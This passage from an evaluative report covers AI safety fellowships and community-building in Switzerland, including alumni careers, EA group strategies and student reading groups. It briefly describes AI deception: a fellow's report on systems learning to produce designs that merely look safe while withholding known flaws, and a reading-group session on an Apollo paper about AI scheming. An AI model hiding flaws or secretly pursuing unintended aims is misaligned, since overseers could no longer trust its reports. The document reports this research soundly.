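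The overlap between work format and programme weakens this test. Almost all CHERI fellows worked partly in person and almost all Cambridge fellows fully in person, while Stanford's were split almost evenly between remote, partly in-person and fully in-person work. Comparing the two in-person formats therefore largely means comparing CHERI with Cambridge. Cambridge fellows rated their enjoyment of the summer about one point higher on a ten-point scale, as did fully in-person fellows in general. The published averages do not separate the effect of meeting every day from the effects of other differences at Cambridge.

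The evidence that remote work was a disadvantage is more convincing, because Stanford had both remote and in-person fellows with the same organisers. Even there, fellows who could travel may have differed from those who could not, for example in how many people they already knew in the field. The contacts counted were also ones that fellows expected to use, and nobody checked the following year whether they had used them.

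### Why the Swiss fellows differed

L Rudolf L suggested three reasons why the Swiss fellows were less committed. CHERI's pool of about 80 applicants may have been too small to contain enough committed people, even though it had advertised mainly through targeted channels. Its contacts may have reached less committed parts of the effective altruism movement. Stanford and Cambridge may also have given more weight to commitment when choosing fellows.

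Nederlof, writing for CHERI, now Pivotal Research, accepted that the size of the pool could be part of the explanation but said CHERI had also deliberately chosen some newcomers. She also corrected the survey overview's account of CHERI's advertising. The overview listed Facebook, where CHERI's founder said it had not advertised, and left out the university newsletters that brought in most of the newcomers.

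The correction weakens one part of the author's reasoning, which treated it as puzzling that targeted advertising had produced less committed applicants. A university newsletter goes to students of every kind, so CHERI's recruitment was broader than the author had believed, and some uncommitted applicants were to be expected.

The size of the applicant pool could by itself produce a difference in commitment. If commitment followed the same bell-shaped distribution among applicants to all three programmes, and each programme took the most committed, CHERI's fellows, the top 26%, would average 1.2 standard deviations above the typical applicant. The figure would be 1.7 for Stanford and 2.2 for Cambridge. CHERI's fellows would then be clearly less committed even without a policy of favouring newcomers. No programme selected on commitment alone, and these gaps are not directly comparable with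 the one in the survey, which was measured among fellows. But they are large enough that the Swiss difference does not prove that CHERI's policy was responsible.

The larger changes among Swiss fellows do not settle the matter either. They could result from a gamble on newcomers, some of whom find a vocation while others lose interest. But larger changes would also be expected in any group that starts further from the top of the scale, since a fellow at 0.5 can move far in either direction, while one at 0.95 can hardly rise.

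Both explanations are probably true in part. Weighing them would require CHERI to compare the applicants it accepted with those it rejected. The policy made a difference if CHERI rejected people who were more committed than some of its fellows, but if few such people applied, the size of the pool was the main reason. No such comparison was found. The answer matters for judging Switzerland as a place to recruit, because a shortage of committed applicants would have constrained CHERI, whereas it could have reversed a preference for newcomers the next year.

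### Three programmes as a natural experiment

L Rudolf L saw the three programmes as a chance to run "a natural experiment on what works". In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researcher's control divide people into groups almost at random, so the researcher can attribute a later difference between the groups to the programme.

In 2022, applicants instead decided where to apply, and each programme then picked fellows by its own criteria. The Swiss fellows already differed from the others when they first answered the survey, so a difference at the end may only reflect that earlier one.

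The programmes also differed in many ways. Cambridge was longer than CHERI, held in one place, more selective and probably better funded. Most Cambridge fellows also credited themselves with more than half of their project idea, while almost every Stanford fellow claimed less than half. If Cambridge fellows had a better summer, any of these differences could be the reason. Three programmes would be too few to test each difference separately even if every fellow had answered every question.

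All the results are also self-reports, mostly given while fellows were still in the programme or had just finished it. Later surveys have the same problem. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a much larger AI safety fellowship, draws on 123 responses to a 2025 survey. It warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and that their view of the programme's effect on them is subjective.

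## Tracing the fellows' research and careers

Outsiders can check what fellows published and where they later worked, unlike fellows' opinions of the programme, but little of this evidence is public for CHERI's three Swiss summers. Nine pieces of writing are visibly linked to the programme, two of them about AI. Pivotal has published lists of fellows' later employers that combine the Swiss and London years, and an outside analyst has collected LinkedIn profiles for about half of the alumni.

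### What the Swiss cohorts published

Eight of the nine pieces, written by six people, appeared on the EA Forum between 2021 and 2023 and carry its tag for CHERI and Pivotal. The ninth is on LessWrong, another discussion site that AI safety researchers use.

| Posted | Subject | About AI | Link to CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | How economists can help to prevent pandemics | No | Tag |
| August 2021 | A way to visualise catastrophic risks | No | Tag |
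| September 2021 | Dislike of ambiguity and work on existential risk | No | Tag |
| September 2021 | Ethical questions in aligning AI | Yes | Author's statement |
| November 2022 | Ways to improve decision-making in institutions | No | Tag |
| July 2023 | Risks from bad governance of space | No | Tag |
| July 2023 | The "long reflection", a proposed period for humanity to settle its values | No | Tag |
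| November 2023 | Space settlement and existential risk | No | Author's statement |
| No date, probably 2023 | Safety checks on designs made by AI | Yes | Author's statement |

A tag is weaker evidence than an author's statement. L Rudolf L's survey has the same tag, although it was not a fellow's project. A June 2024 post about alliances between AI companies also has the tag, but it appeared four weeks before that year's fellowship began. One person wrote both July 2023 posts, which came out in the third and fourth weeks of the Geneva programme. They may be quick work by a 2023 fellow or late work by a 2022 fellow.

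The nine pieces are probably a small part of what fellows wrote. Judging by the dates, at most three of the 21 fellows in the 2022 cohort wrote any of them. The others may have abandoned their projects, passed the results to a mentor or published without mentioning CHERI. Searches found no journal article, preprint or policy brief that credits the programme, and no list of projects from the Swiss summers. The lack of policy briefs is surprising for 2023, when CHERI particularly wanted fellows interested in governance, but some fellows may have written for organisations that kept the work internal.

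Pivotal Research now says its fellows typically produce a paper or policy brief, and that blog posts are also common. It links to the latest cohort's projects but only to some earlier ones, and organisers have an incentive to choose the best.

Two pieces out of nine do not show what share of the fellows worked on AI, because the EA Forum's list omits the LessWrong report, and other fellows with technical projects may also have posted elsewhere. But the subjects seem to have changed after the move to London. All three tagged research posts from 2024 are about AI, compared with one of the eight from the Swiss years.

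### Four of the projects

Four of the pieces give an idea of what someone could do in a summer. None of them involved an experiment.

The fellow who wrote about AI in 2021 asked which ethical questions developers would face if they tried to give an AGI human values. Many of these questions belong to metaethics, the study of what morality is and whether there are moral truths. The fellow produced a six-part research agenda, based on reading and argument, with long lists of open questions.

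The fellow opposed building an AGI without any particular values and trusting it to work out what is right. Developers might do this if they reject the orthogonality thesis, the view that greater intelligence does not automatically bring better goals. But even if moral truths exist and the system discovers them, it may not act on them. The plan works only if knowing what is right is enough to motivate any intelligent being, and the fellow argued that nobody should be confident enough of this to take the risk. The fellow also warned against permanently fixing today's values in an AGI, since people might later find that those values were wrong.

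The fellow started with a few dozen hours of background in metaethics and about as much in AGI. They found weekly video calls with a mentor very valuable. The agenda is most useful as a map for other newcomers. It had no comments on the forum by November 2024.

Another post from September 2021, which only its tag links to CHERI, is about choosing a cause. Its author asked whether people who dislike ambiguity, meaning risks whose probability they do not know, should work on existential risk or on projects that help others sooner. The author used the alpha-maxmin model, which scores each option by its worst and best expected results:

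score = α × worst + (1 − α) × best

The more someone dislikes ambiguity, the closer α is to 1.

The answer depends on what the person knows about the work on existential risk. If that work is sure to prevent a catastrophe, the uncertainty is about what happens without it, so someone who dislikes ambiguity has an extra reason to do it. If the work is necessary but may not be enough, the uncertainty is about what happens with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quicker project is certain to be worth 20, while work on existential risk could be worth anything from 5 to 65. The work on existential risk then scores 35 with α at 0.5, which is better than the quicker project, but only 11 with α at 0.9, which is worse.

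The author thought people could more plausibly know that such work was necessary than that it was sufficient. If so, a dislike of ambiguity counts against working on existential risk. This is awkward for the programme, which recruits people to do that work.

Christopher Lankhof wrote *Security Among The Stars* for the 2022 programme, and it came out more than a year later, in 2023. Lankhof asked how far settlements in space would protect humanity from extinction, and assessed how each widely accepted existential risk would change if people no longer lived only on Earth. Settlement would immediately reduce the danger from a supervolcanic eruption but not from rogue AI. Settlers would also have to stop a disaster in one place from spreading to others. Lankhof suggested policies for this, but acknowledged that making settlements more resilient would also make them less economically viable.

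The LessWrong report, *A Conceptual Framework and Preliminary Proposals for AI Alignment and Safety*, is the most technical of the four. It discusses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the fellow probably took part that summer. The report is about the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If developers reward an AI system for designs that people judge to be safe, it may learn to produce designs that merely look safe. The system may contain information about a flaw but leave it out of its answers, and researchers want a way to extract that information.

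The fellow started from Comprehensive AI Services, a model by the researcher K. Eric Drexler in which advanced AI consists of many specialised services instead of one general agent. Because each service has a short, limited task, problems such as specification gaming should be easier to manage. The fellow's proposal, called FROST-TEE, divides a safety check between two services:

1. A design analysis model examines a design and describes its properties, including possible weaknesses.
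2. A separate assessment service, run by a trusted third party, uses this analysis to decide whether to certify the design as safe.

The models would run in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that protect programs from tampering. Cryptographic signatures would show that nobody had altered the analysis on its way to the assessor.

A signature can prove that an analysis arrived unchanged, but not that it was honest. To address honesty, the fellow outlined a method combining two existing techniques. One searches a language model for an internal pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The other shifts the model's internal activity towards truthful answers as it responds. The fellow had not tested any of these ideas and warned that the report, as a novice's work, might contain errors. The fellow also conceded that developers now tend to train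 one large model and adapt it to many tasks, which challenges some of Drexler's assumptions.

The fellow mainly wanted to learn about AI safety and thought the project had achieved that. Gooen of the Long-Term Future Fund had likewise valued the first cohort's projects mainly as a sign of what the fellows might do later, and by that standard their careers matter more than their posts.

### Pivotal's account of its alumni

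In April 2026, Pivotal Research named nine places where some of its 129 alumni had gone on to work:

- the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body
- GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and SaferAI, which work on AI policy and risk management
- the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI
- Timaeus and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which carry out or fund research
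- Google DeepMind
- a fellowship at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models

A few alumni had founded organisations, and Pivotal gave PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai as examples. Others had started doctorates at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL and Max Planck.

Many of these organisations are well regarded in AI safety, but Pivotal did not say how many alumni are at each. Sixteen people, or 12% of the alumni, would be enough to make the whole list true, with one at each of the nine workplaces, three founders and one doctoral student at each of the four institutions.

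Some of the jobs were probably temporary, too. Anthropic's fellowship is a fixed-term post. In a 2025 call, Pivotal Research mentioned IAPS only as the host of another fellowship that Pivotal fellows had joined, so "work" there may mean a few more months as a fellow. The seventh cohort had finished ten days before Pivotal published the 2026 list. Pivotal put that cohort's acceptance rate for extensions at about 90%, so many of its members were probably still working on their fellowship projects.

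If CHERI filled all 14 places in 2021 and took 21 fellows in 2023, the same number as in 2022, then 56 alumni, or 43% of the total, came from the Swiss summers. Even so, it is possible that all the employers on the list hired only alumni from the London years.

Pivotal's successive lists slightly narrow down which cohorts the founders came from. The 2025 call, for the sixth cohort, already named PRISM Evals and another organisation, KIRA, so their founders came from the first five cohorts, three of which were Swiss. But the call referred to fellows "from recent years", which makes the later cohorts more likely. Häberli and Tilman named Catalyze Impact in their call for the seventh cohort, and Moirai first appeared in the April 2026 list. KIRA is missing from both later lists, and may have closed, or the organisers may have picked other examples.

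### A dataset of LinkedIn profiles

Christopher Clay took a more systematic approach in *Where do AI safety fellows go*, going through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows by hand. They came from nine programmes that Clay thought could lead directly to a job, including Pivotal, the much larger MATS, and ERA, the successor to the Cambridge programme. Clay counted how many had done another fellowship before or after.

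| | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Before, after or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) | 139 (21.5%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) | 17 (25.4%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) | 25 (29.8%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) | 45 (20.6%) |

Pivotal's fellows were slightly more likely than average to do another fellowship afterwards, but the difference comes to fewer than three people.

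Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another programme. One reader disagreed, comparing them to students who do several internships before graduating. Another wondered how many came back mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant. For a newcomer of the kind CHERI looked for in 2022, a second fellowship could be a good sign, since the first one did not put them off. Repeat fellowships also make successes harder to count. Clay found four moves between Pivotal and GovAI's fellowship, and both programmes could list the same four people among their successful alumni.

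Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but stressed that the figure was preliminary. AI tools had extracted some of the data, and Clay had judged who worked in AI safety by eye, without a formal definition. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Those fellows may be speeding up the development that AI safety groups worry about.

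The dataset covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay estimated that they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. Its 67 Pivotal profiles would be 52% of the alumni Pivotal counted in April 2026, and a larger share if Clay collected them when there were fewer alumni. A reader pointed out that MATS claimed 446 alumni, about twice as many as Clay had found, and suspected that the missing ones were more likely to have left the field. If so, the 80% is too high. For example, if Clay found half of all alumni and only 40% of the rest work in AI safety, the true share is 60%.

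The dataset also appears to have gaps. Clay counted nine moves between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four of the 12 IAPS alumni in the dataset had done any other fellowship, so the IAPS total probably leaves out some people who went there. The Swiss cohorts may be particularly hard to find. Clay does not mention CHERI, Pivotal's old name, and a 2022 fellow whose profile uses only that name might not appear under Pivotal.

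### From an alumni count to an effect

It is still an open question how many fellows would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. Clay called this the "Golden Egg" of the unanswered questions and asked readers for ideas on how to answer it. Several people who run fellowships had told Clay they wanted the figure.

Pivotal's effect on the number of people in AI safety depends heavily on how many of its alumni would have worked in the field anyway. If Clay's 80% applies to all 129 alumni, about 103 of them work in AI safety. The example here assumes that either 50% or 70% of the 129 would have done so anyway, though neither rate comes from data.

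(80% − 50%) × 129 ≈ 39 people

(80% − 70%) × 129 ≈ 13 people

Raising the assumed rate by 20 percentage points removes two thirds of the effect. If only 60% of alumni work in the field, the effect is 13 people at the lower rate and minus 13 at the higher one. A negative effect would mean that the fellowship had driven people away from the field.

The higher rate is plausible. At the start of the summer, fellows in the 2022 survey estimated their chances of a career in the field at about 80% on average, although they already knew they had a place.

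CHERI had 21 fellows in 2022. On the same assumptions, that 80% entered the field and either 50% or 70% would have done so anyway, the programme added about six people or two. But CHERI chose some newcomers, so both shares were probably lower. If 50% entered the field and 30% would have done so anyway, the programme added about four people, twice as many as in the 70% case. A programme that accepts newcomers can therefore have a smaller share of alumni working in the field and still add more people to it.

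### Alumni in Switzerland

The public record does not show how many alumni stayed in Switzerland or returned there. According to Pivotal Research, at least one started a doctorate at EPFL, though not necessarily on AI safety. Pivotal did not specify whether its alumni at Google DeepMind work in Zurich. Most of the other employers it named are British or American.

Even a count of alumni who now live in Switzerland would be hard to interpret without knowing where they lived before, since by 2023 CHERI no longer required applicants to have a tie to the country. If an ETH Zurich graduate takes a job in London, Switzerland loses someone who might have helped to build a local community. A student from abroad who goes home after eight weeks in Geneva is a smaller loss, because they may never have planned to stay.

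An evaluator could find out much of this without great expense. LinkedIn profiles often include a location and education history, and Clay offers the raw data to people who explain what they want it for. CHERI's lists of participants would be a better starting point because they also include fellows who have left the field or never mention the programme online.

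## Effective altruism groups in their own strategy papers

CHERI came out of a network of effective altruism groups that was already several years old. Organisers in that network twice described in detail how they planned to recruit people, first in Geneva in 2018 and then for the whole country in 2024. These plans are evidence of what the organisers intended, and only a few parts of them can be compared with later figures.

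### From student groups to a national association

Effective altruism in Switzerland began outside Geneva. In 2014 an association called GBS Switzerland had local chapters at universities in Basel, Bern and St. Gallen, which held 40 talks and meetups that year, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation. The foundation, a charity based in Basel and Berlin, took over GBS Switzerland's activities and money in November 2015. The foundation's aims ranged from reducing poverty and animal suffering to promoting a responsible approach to future technologies.

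The Effective Altruism Foundation's *ANBI Information* lists a second predecessor, a Basel association called Effective Altruism Switzerland, which dissolved on 15 December 2015. Today's EA Switzerland is a different body with the same name and abbreviation, EACH.

EA Geneva started two months before the Basel association dissolved. According to EA Switzerland, it shared a history with the Effective Altruism Foundation but soon became a separate project. Its founders ran it alongside their studies until July 2017, when it took on full-time staff. In 2018 the foundation published a guide to running local groups and hosted a retreat for them, but it later stepped back from this kind of work. Its *Our plans for 2019* announced a stronger focus on its core priorities. The foundation has been in liquidation since December 2024.

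EA Geneva later merged with EA Zurich to form EA Switzerland. The new name was in use by December 2021, when the Long-Term Future Fund listed its PIBBSS grant under that name. No founding date was found for EA Lausanne. In 2018 the Geneva organisers cited Lausanne residents as an example of a sub-community within their group, which suggests that Lausanne did not yet have a strong group of its own.

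### EA Geneva's funnel in 2018

The Geneva organisers wanted to move people into the jobs where they could do the most good worldwide, and to have a healthy local group whose members helped each other develop. They worried that these goals could conflict, since a group that serves its members' needs may achieve little outside itself.

Their funnel had three circles, and people moved inwards by completing a workshop:

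1. **Public.** Anyone could come to one themed social a month, while a second was closed to the public. Each opened with a ten-minute introduction to effective altruism, followed by an hour or two on a topic that a member presented, and then time to talk.
2. **Member.** People became members by completing an introductory workshop. The six-hour curriculum covered the movement's principles, how to compare causes, cost-benefit analysis, ethics, human rationality and career planning. Anyone who signed up had to commit to half an hour of reading beforehand, partly to discourage people who were not very interested.
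3. **Core.** An advanced workshop was to lead from membership to the core. Only people who had had good one-to-one conversations with at least two core members would receive an invitation.

The organisers allowed people to become members without the workshop only if two core members had each met them and judged that they already knew the material. Knowledge was therefore the main condition for moving up, whereas people could reach the last step of EA Switzerland's 2024 funnel by applying for a grant or a job.

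Alongside these activities, the organisers held one-to-one meetings of 30 to 60 minutes to discuss careers and clear up doubts, and logged notes in a tracking system. They considered these meetings among the most effective ways of finding future core members. In hindsight, they thought most of their early attempts to offer a wider range of activities had been a waste of time, and that they would have learned faster by sticking to a few essential ones.

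Working groups were meant to turn interest into output, such as reports and project proposals. At least two core members had to lead each group and write a plan with goals and measures of success. Ordinary members could propose or join a group but not lead one. Leaders sent weekly updates and came to a monthly meeting. The organisers also wanted a project's possible harms assessed in advance.

*Effective Altruism Geneva*, an older profile by EA Geneva, mentions working groups on policy strategy and AI safety, and says the community was building the capacity to do professional policy research on existential risk from within Europe. So AI safety was part of a general effective altruism group in Geneva several years before CHERI's first summer. No account was found of what the AI safety working group produced.

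In 2018, the organisers reported that public meetups drew 15 to 30 people and that EA Geneva had 83 members and was gaining about 20 a quarter. They expected only 10% to 30% of members to become actively involved beyond the occasional meetup. They counted 15 people, or 18% of the membership, as the core. The advanced workshop had not yet taken place, so they based this count on active people they knew already had the knowledge.

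They expected the core to grow two- to fourfold by the end of the year, which would have meant 30 to 60 people. About a year later it had just over 30, so growth was slower than forecast or at the bottom of the range. By then they had replaced the single workshops with a series of introductory seminars and a personalised fellowship, so the core may have been defined differently in the two counts. They gave no new figure for total membership.

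Ten to 20 of the about 30 core members were also leaving each year. The organisers thought that they needed 20 to 30 new core members a year to keep growing, and that growth would probably stall within two years. Well over 30 people must have been in the core at some point. Some of those who left Geneva may have done useful work elsewhere, but a count of local members would not include them.

### Two tracks in the 2024 strategy

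EA Switzerland's 2024 strategy treats effective altruism as the question of how to do the most good, not as a list of approved causes. It describes two ways people come to effective altruism. Some are drawn first to the question and the principles, and settle on a cause later. Others already care about a cause such as AI or biosecurity, come to an event on it and learn about effective altruism there.

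To serve both, the association planned a track on EA principles (with introductory talks and courses) and separate tracks for particular causes. It intended to give 60% of its community-building effort to principles and 40% to causes.

| | Principles track (60%) | Cause tracks (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tends to come | Generalists | Specialists |
| Reasons for it | People may find it easier to change career if they are committed to the principles and not to one cause | Concrete topics are easier to explain than philosophy, and much of the impact lies in this work |
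| Worries about it | The ideas are abstract, and some people leave before they find anything concrete to do | People may never adopt the principles, or may drift away from them |

The 60/40 split between the principles and cause tracks understates how important the cause tracks were meant to be for recruitment. EA Switzerland wanted to spend about the same amount of effort on moving people into new careers through each side, but the principles track also covered donations and discussion of effective altruism itself. If, hypothetically, career work made up half of the principles work and three quarters of the cause work, each would account for 30% of the total.

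The association named outside influences on this balance. Ben Todd, a prominent figure in the movement, had written about how his views changed after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism. EA Switzerland took from his piece that the movement's name might not suit wide public outreach. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had argued that people can care about existential risk without accepting effective altruism first. AI risk had become a common public concern, so introducing people to it through effective altruism was probably not the most effective route. An influence in the other direction was the philosopher William MacAskill, who had written that he was afraid AI might "eat" effective altruism.

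EA Switzerland's main objection to recruiting by cause was that it could make people less willing to change course. Someone who identifies strongly with AI safety may find it hard to accept that another problem, or another approach to the same problem, deserves their time more. A group of such people can reinforce each other's views. The association hoped these people would spend some time on the principles track, and it wanted to remain open to being proved wrong by a member.

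How much this matters depends on the goal. A movement that wants people to choose among causes has partly failed if a recruit never considers the choice. If the goal is only AI safety, the harm is smaller and comes from recruits who pick less useful projects within the field. The strategy contains no evidence on whether people who arrive through a cause choose worse projects. An evaluator could check by comparing the later work of people recruited on each track.

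AI safety groups belong to the cause tracks. EA Switzerland planned to support them along with Pivotal, groups working on alternative proteins and a project called Swiss AI Safety Camps. Its example of a path through a cause track does not require an introduction to effective altruism. Someone hears about an event on catastrophic risks and follows a group such as Safe AI Lausanne. They then help an organising team or take part in an Alignment Jam, a short research hackathon, and finally apply for a research grant or a job.

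Zurich AI Safety is an example of such a group beginning to separate. In 2025, when volunteers still ran it, the group was applying with EA Switzerland for money to hire a director. By March 2026 it had secured enough to fund the post full-time for 14 months. The director's tasks included preparing the group to operate independently. The job required a commitment to safe AI and an understanding of existential risk, but not a belief in effective altruism. EA Switzerland was still providing individual career support to the group's participants.

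The percentages in the strategy describe planned effort and exclude operational work, which had taken up so much of 2023 that the two staff members found it hard to estimate how much a normal year would require. The calendar of events was also a goal, and the organisers did not expect to hold every event in a given year. No later breakdown of how the staff spent their time was found.

The staff also had doubts about relying on students, who tend to leave after a few years, forcing organisers to keep rebuilding. They considered focusing more on people who planned to stay in a city long-term, who could mentor others and remember what earlier organisers had learned. When a reader asked how the idea was going, EA Switzerland replied that it mostly left this to local groups and had not tried it nationally. Turnover in Geneva's core a few years earlier suggests the problem was real.

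### Members, staff and groups in 2026

The figures of about 200 active members and two full-time organisers come from an undated profile by EA Switzerland that does not define "active member". No other membership figure was found, and this one cannot be compared with the 83 members in Geneva in 2018, nearly all of whom had taken a workshop. In its 2024 strategy, the association described the community as mainly professionals and estimated that more than 80% came from abroad.

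The staff figure is out of date, or at least incomplete. An April 2026 note in EA Switzerland's *How to use that handbook* lists a team of three. In July 2026 EA Switzerland listed four people: a director, a programme manager, an office and community manager, and an events manager. It was also looking for a fifth, at a salary of CHF 75,000 to 80,000. The list does not show who works full-time, so the number of full-time posts may have grown by less than the headcount.

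The fifth person would run the Impact Cohort, a career programme that started in spring 2025 and runs about three times a year. Participants are mostly between 25 and 35. In the first four weeks, each works towards one concrete goal, with a call from an organiser, weekly reminders and a day of working together in Zurich. Those who make progress can join a smaller group with more frequent coaching.

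So far, most of the career changes that EA Switzerland attributes to the cohort have been into AI safety. The 2024 strategy anticipated something like this, arguing that even recruitment based on principles would probably lead many people to the causes funders preferred. But EA Switzerland did not publish the number of career changes or say how many participants already wanted to work on AI when they applied.

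The five city groups differ in how active they are. EA Zurich's *EAZ City Meetup* announced a meetup for the 20th of every month in 2026. EA Lausanne had a discussion evening and a hike on its calendar in the spring. In Geneva, where the movement once had its largest documented programme, EA Geneva's *Effective Altruism Geneva* now offers a Signal group for news of ad hoc events and invites anyone who wants to organise something to get in touch.

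Three bodies use the name EA Geneva: the association from 2015, which still hosts EA Switzerland legally, the loose city group, and the student association at the University of Geneva. The student association has a much fuller programme. For 2025/2026 it planned lunches every second Thursday, a monthly discussion group and guest talks. Its vice-president was due to give a public introduction to effective altruism in February 2026, according to EA Geneva's *Intro to Effective Altruism*. Regular activity in Geneva therefore depends largely on students, whose turnover worried EA Switzerland.

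### The Simon Institute

CHERI came out of these groups, as did the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that two former organisers, Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert, founded in 2021. Stauffer co-founded EA Geneva, according to his biography on the funding platform Manifund. Seifert was a co-founder of EA Switzerland and made it a professionally run association with roughly CHF 500,000 to spend each year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Konrad Seifert*. Each biography also describes its subject as a board member of the association he co-founded.

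Stauffer and Seifert (2021), in *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, presented the institute as an organisation for international policymakers. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the FTX-funded Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. That is more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave for CHERI's fellowship. The institute has since moved closer to AI safety. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes its current focus as diplomacy on the most advanced AI. It studies international AI governance, brings technical and policy experts together and teaches diplomats about the technology.

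The institute fits EA Geneva's early ambition to do policy research from within Europe, and it has kept two of the movement's organisers in the city. It is weaker evidence that the funnel works, because its founders were the people who built the funnel. Both had studied international relations, Seifert only briefly, and Stauffer had also worked on science policy in Geneva. They might have started a policy organisation without EA Geneva, although running the group probably gave them management and fundraising experience and contacts with donors.

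In December 2022 Stauffer gave a talk at EPFL on why the movement should start more large projects in Switzerland. EPFL's announcement, *Building Large Scale EA Projects in Switzerland*, described starting such projects as a possible career for many people. No record was found of anyone who started an organisation after hearing the talk.

### The coworking space in Zurich

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of CHF 90,756 (about $101,000 at the time) to EA Switzerland for a coworking space in Zurich. The space was for researchers and other professionals working on AI safety or other global catastrophic risks. Unlike a course, a shared office can give someone who works remotely for a foreign organisation a reason to stay in Zurich and colleagues to talk to.

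A space of this kind still runs under the name PEAKS, at Zeughausstrasse 31 in central Zurich. The listing for PEAKS's *Tuesday Writing Circle*, a weekly session for people writing forum posts, theses or policy briefs, describes PEAKS as a coworking space for effective altruism and AI safety. An earlier listing, EA Zurich's *Public Co-Working in the Zurich Office*, gives the same address and mentions full-time residents and a limited number of desks. PEAKS is very probably the office that the grant supported, or its direct successor, but no source explicitly connects the two.

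EA Switzerland's programme manager, who works in the space and posts on the EA Forum as mariuswenk, says it has around 15 desks and that many of its users work on AI safety. Several do so full-time, according to Zurich AI Safety's *AI Futures Unplugged*. The organisations with desks there include EA Switzerland, Zurich AI Safety, the donation platform Effektiv Spenden and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

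If the grant paid for 15 desks for one year, it came to about CHF 500 per desk a month:

CHF 90,756 ÷ (15 desks × 12 months) ≈ CHF 504

Open Philanthropy did not publish the length of the grant, and the number of desks may have been different in 2023. It is unclear who pays the rent now.

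## Student AI safety groups at ETH Zurich and EPFL in their event listings

The PEAKS office is for people who already work on AI safety, while the groups at ETH Zurich and EPFL mainly try to reach people who are still choosing a career. They offer introductory evenings, courses, reading groups, public panels and weekend hackathons. Their event listings describe these activities in some detail, and many include the number of sign-ups.

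### From a reading group to Zurich AI Safety

Zurich AI Safety began as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment, according to its 2026 advertisement for a director. The Zürich AI Alignment Group on the EA Forum is therefore almost certainly the same group under its earlier name. Since 2022 the group has also organised talks, social gatherings and courses. When it advertised the director's post, it had seven volunteers, whose activities included co-working days at PEAKS.

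No record was found that ETH formally recognises the group as a student organisation. It has held events in ETH's main building, and the organisers of one *AI Safety Intro Evening* called themselves "a group of students", but its members also include researchers and professionals. One of the new director's tasks is to find ETH professors and doctoral researchers whose work is relevant to AI safety and interest them in collaborating, which suggests the group still had few links with university staff.

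The introductory evenings lasted an hour and a half and required no previous knowledge. The organisers explained current problems around AGI, what researchers were doing about them and how worried people should be. They also presented their six-week AGI Safety Fundamentals course at one of the evenings. At another *AI Safety Intro Evening*, they planned to present their autumn events instead.

The group later added *AI Futures*, a series of six sessions for students, professionals and anyone curious about AI. It starts with today's technology and moves on to AGI, forecasts and the difficulty of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Each session combines explanations with group discussions and exercises. In a 2025 advertisement for the director's post, Zurich AI Safety reported that the series had attracted up to 40 new participants per session.

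Organisers in Zurich set up an *ML Bootcamp study group* for people with some mathematics and programming experience. It was based on the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a machine learning course for aspiring AI safety research engineers. Because ARENA accepts few applicants, the organisers planned a shorter local version with three-hour meetings every other Saturday. Participants worked through the programming exercises on their own and could ask each other for help. Topics included reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers.

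### Recent papers in Zurich

The paper reading group's organisers recommend some experience in machine learning and some background in AI security, or completion of the Zurich course or a similar one. Anyone unsure can check whether they recognise the topics in an online syllabus. The syllabus is probably the one for AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, which is intended mainly for people with a technical background who are considering AI safety research.

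Three of the group's sessions show how closely it follows current research:

- One was about a paper by Apollo Research on preventing scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Zurich AI Safety had a co-author of the paper, Alex Lloyd, present it.
- Another was about subliminal learning, in which language models pass on behavioural traits through data that have no apparent connection with those traits. Zurich AI Safety also planned to discuss unfinished research by Isaia Gisler on the same effect in natural language.
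- A third dealt with Anthropic's assessment of the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic had withheld it from general release and given selected organisations access so that they could fix the flaws. Zurich AI Safety suggested four parts of the assessment as reading and promised a summary before the discussion.

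Lloyd's and Gisler's sessions let participants question a researcher about their own work, which is hard to offer in a course. Apollo has desks at PEAKS, so some of this expertise is nearby. The group's older profile, under the name Zürich AI Alignment Group, also mentions joint research projects but does not identify any.

### The four-week fellowship at EPFL

The spring 2026 fellowship at EPFL was a reading course. Participants received a free dinner at each session, but the organisers did not advertise a stipend, mentor or research project like those CHERI offered. The listing does not name a host. Safe AI Lausanne is a likely host, since its own reading group started the day before in the same part of the campus, but this is unconfirmed.

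The *AI Safety Fellowship* met on four Thursday evenings between 19 March and 16 April, with a break for Easter. In each 90-minute session, participants read for 40 minutes and then discussed the text, so nobody had to prepare at home. The main text was the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. The course was for bachelor's and master's students at EPFL and the University of Lausanne. They did not need to know anything about AI safety, but the organisers assumed that they understood the basics of model training.

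Week 1 covers why alignment differs from debugging. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty instruction and correct it. A trained AI model's behaviour depends on a vast number of values set in training, so there is no such line of code to correct. Developers can test and retrain the model, but good test results do not guarantee good behaviour in situations they did not test.

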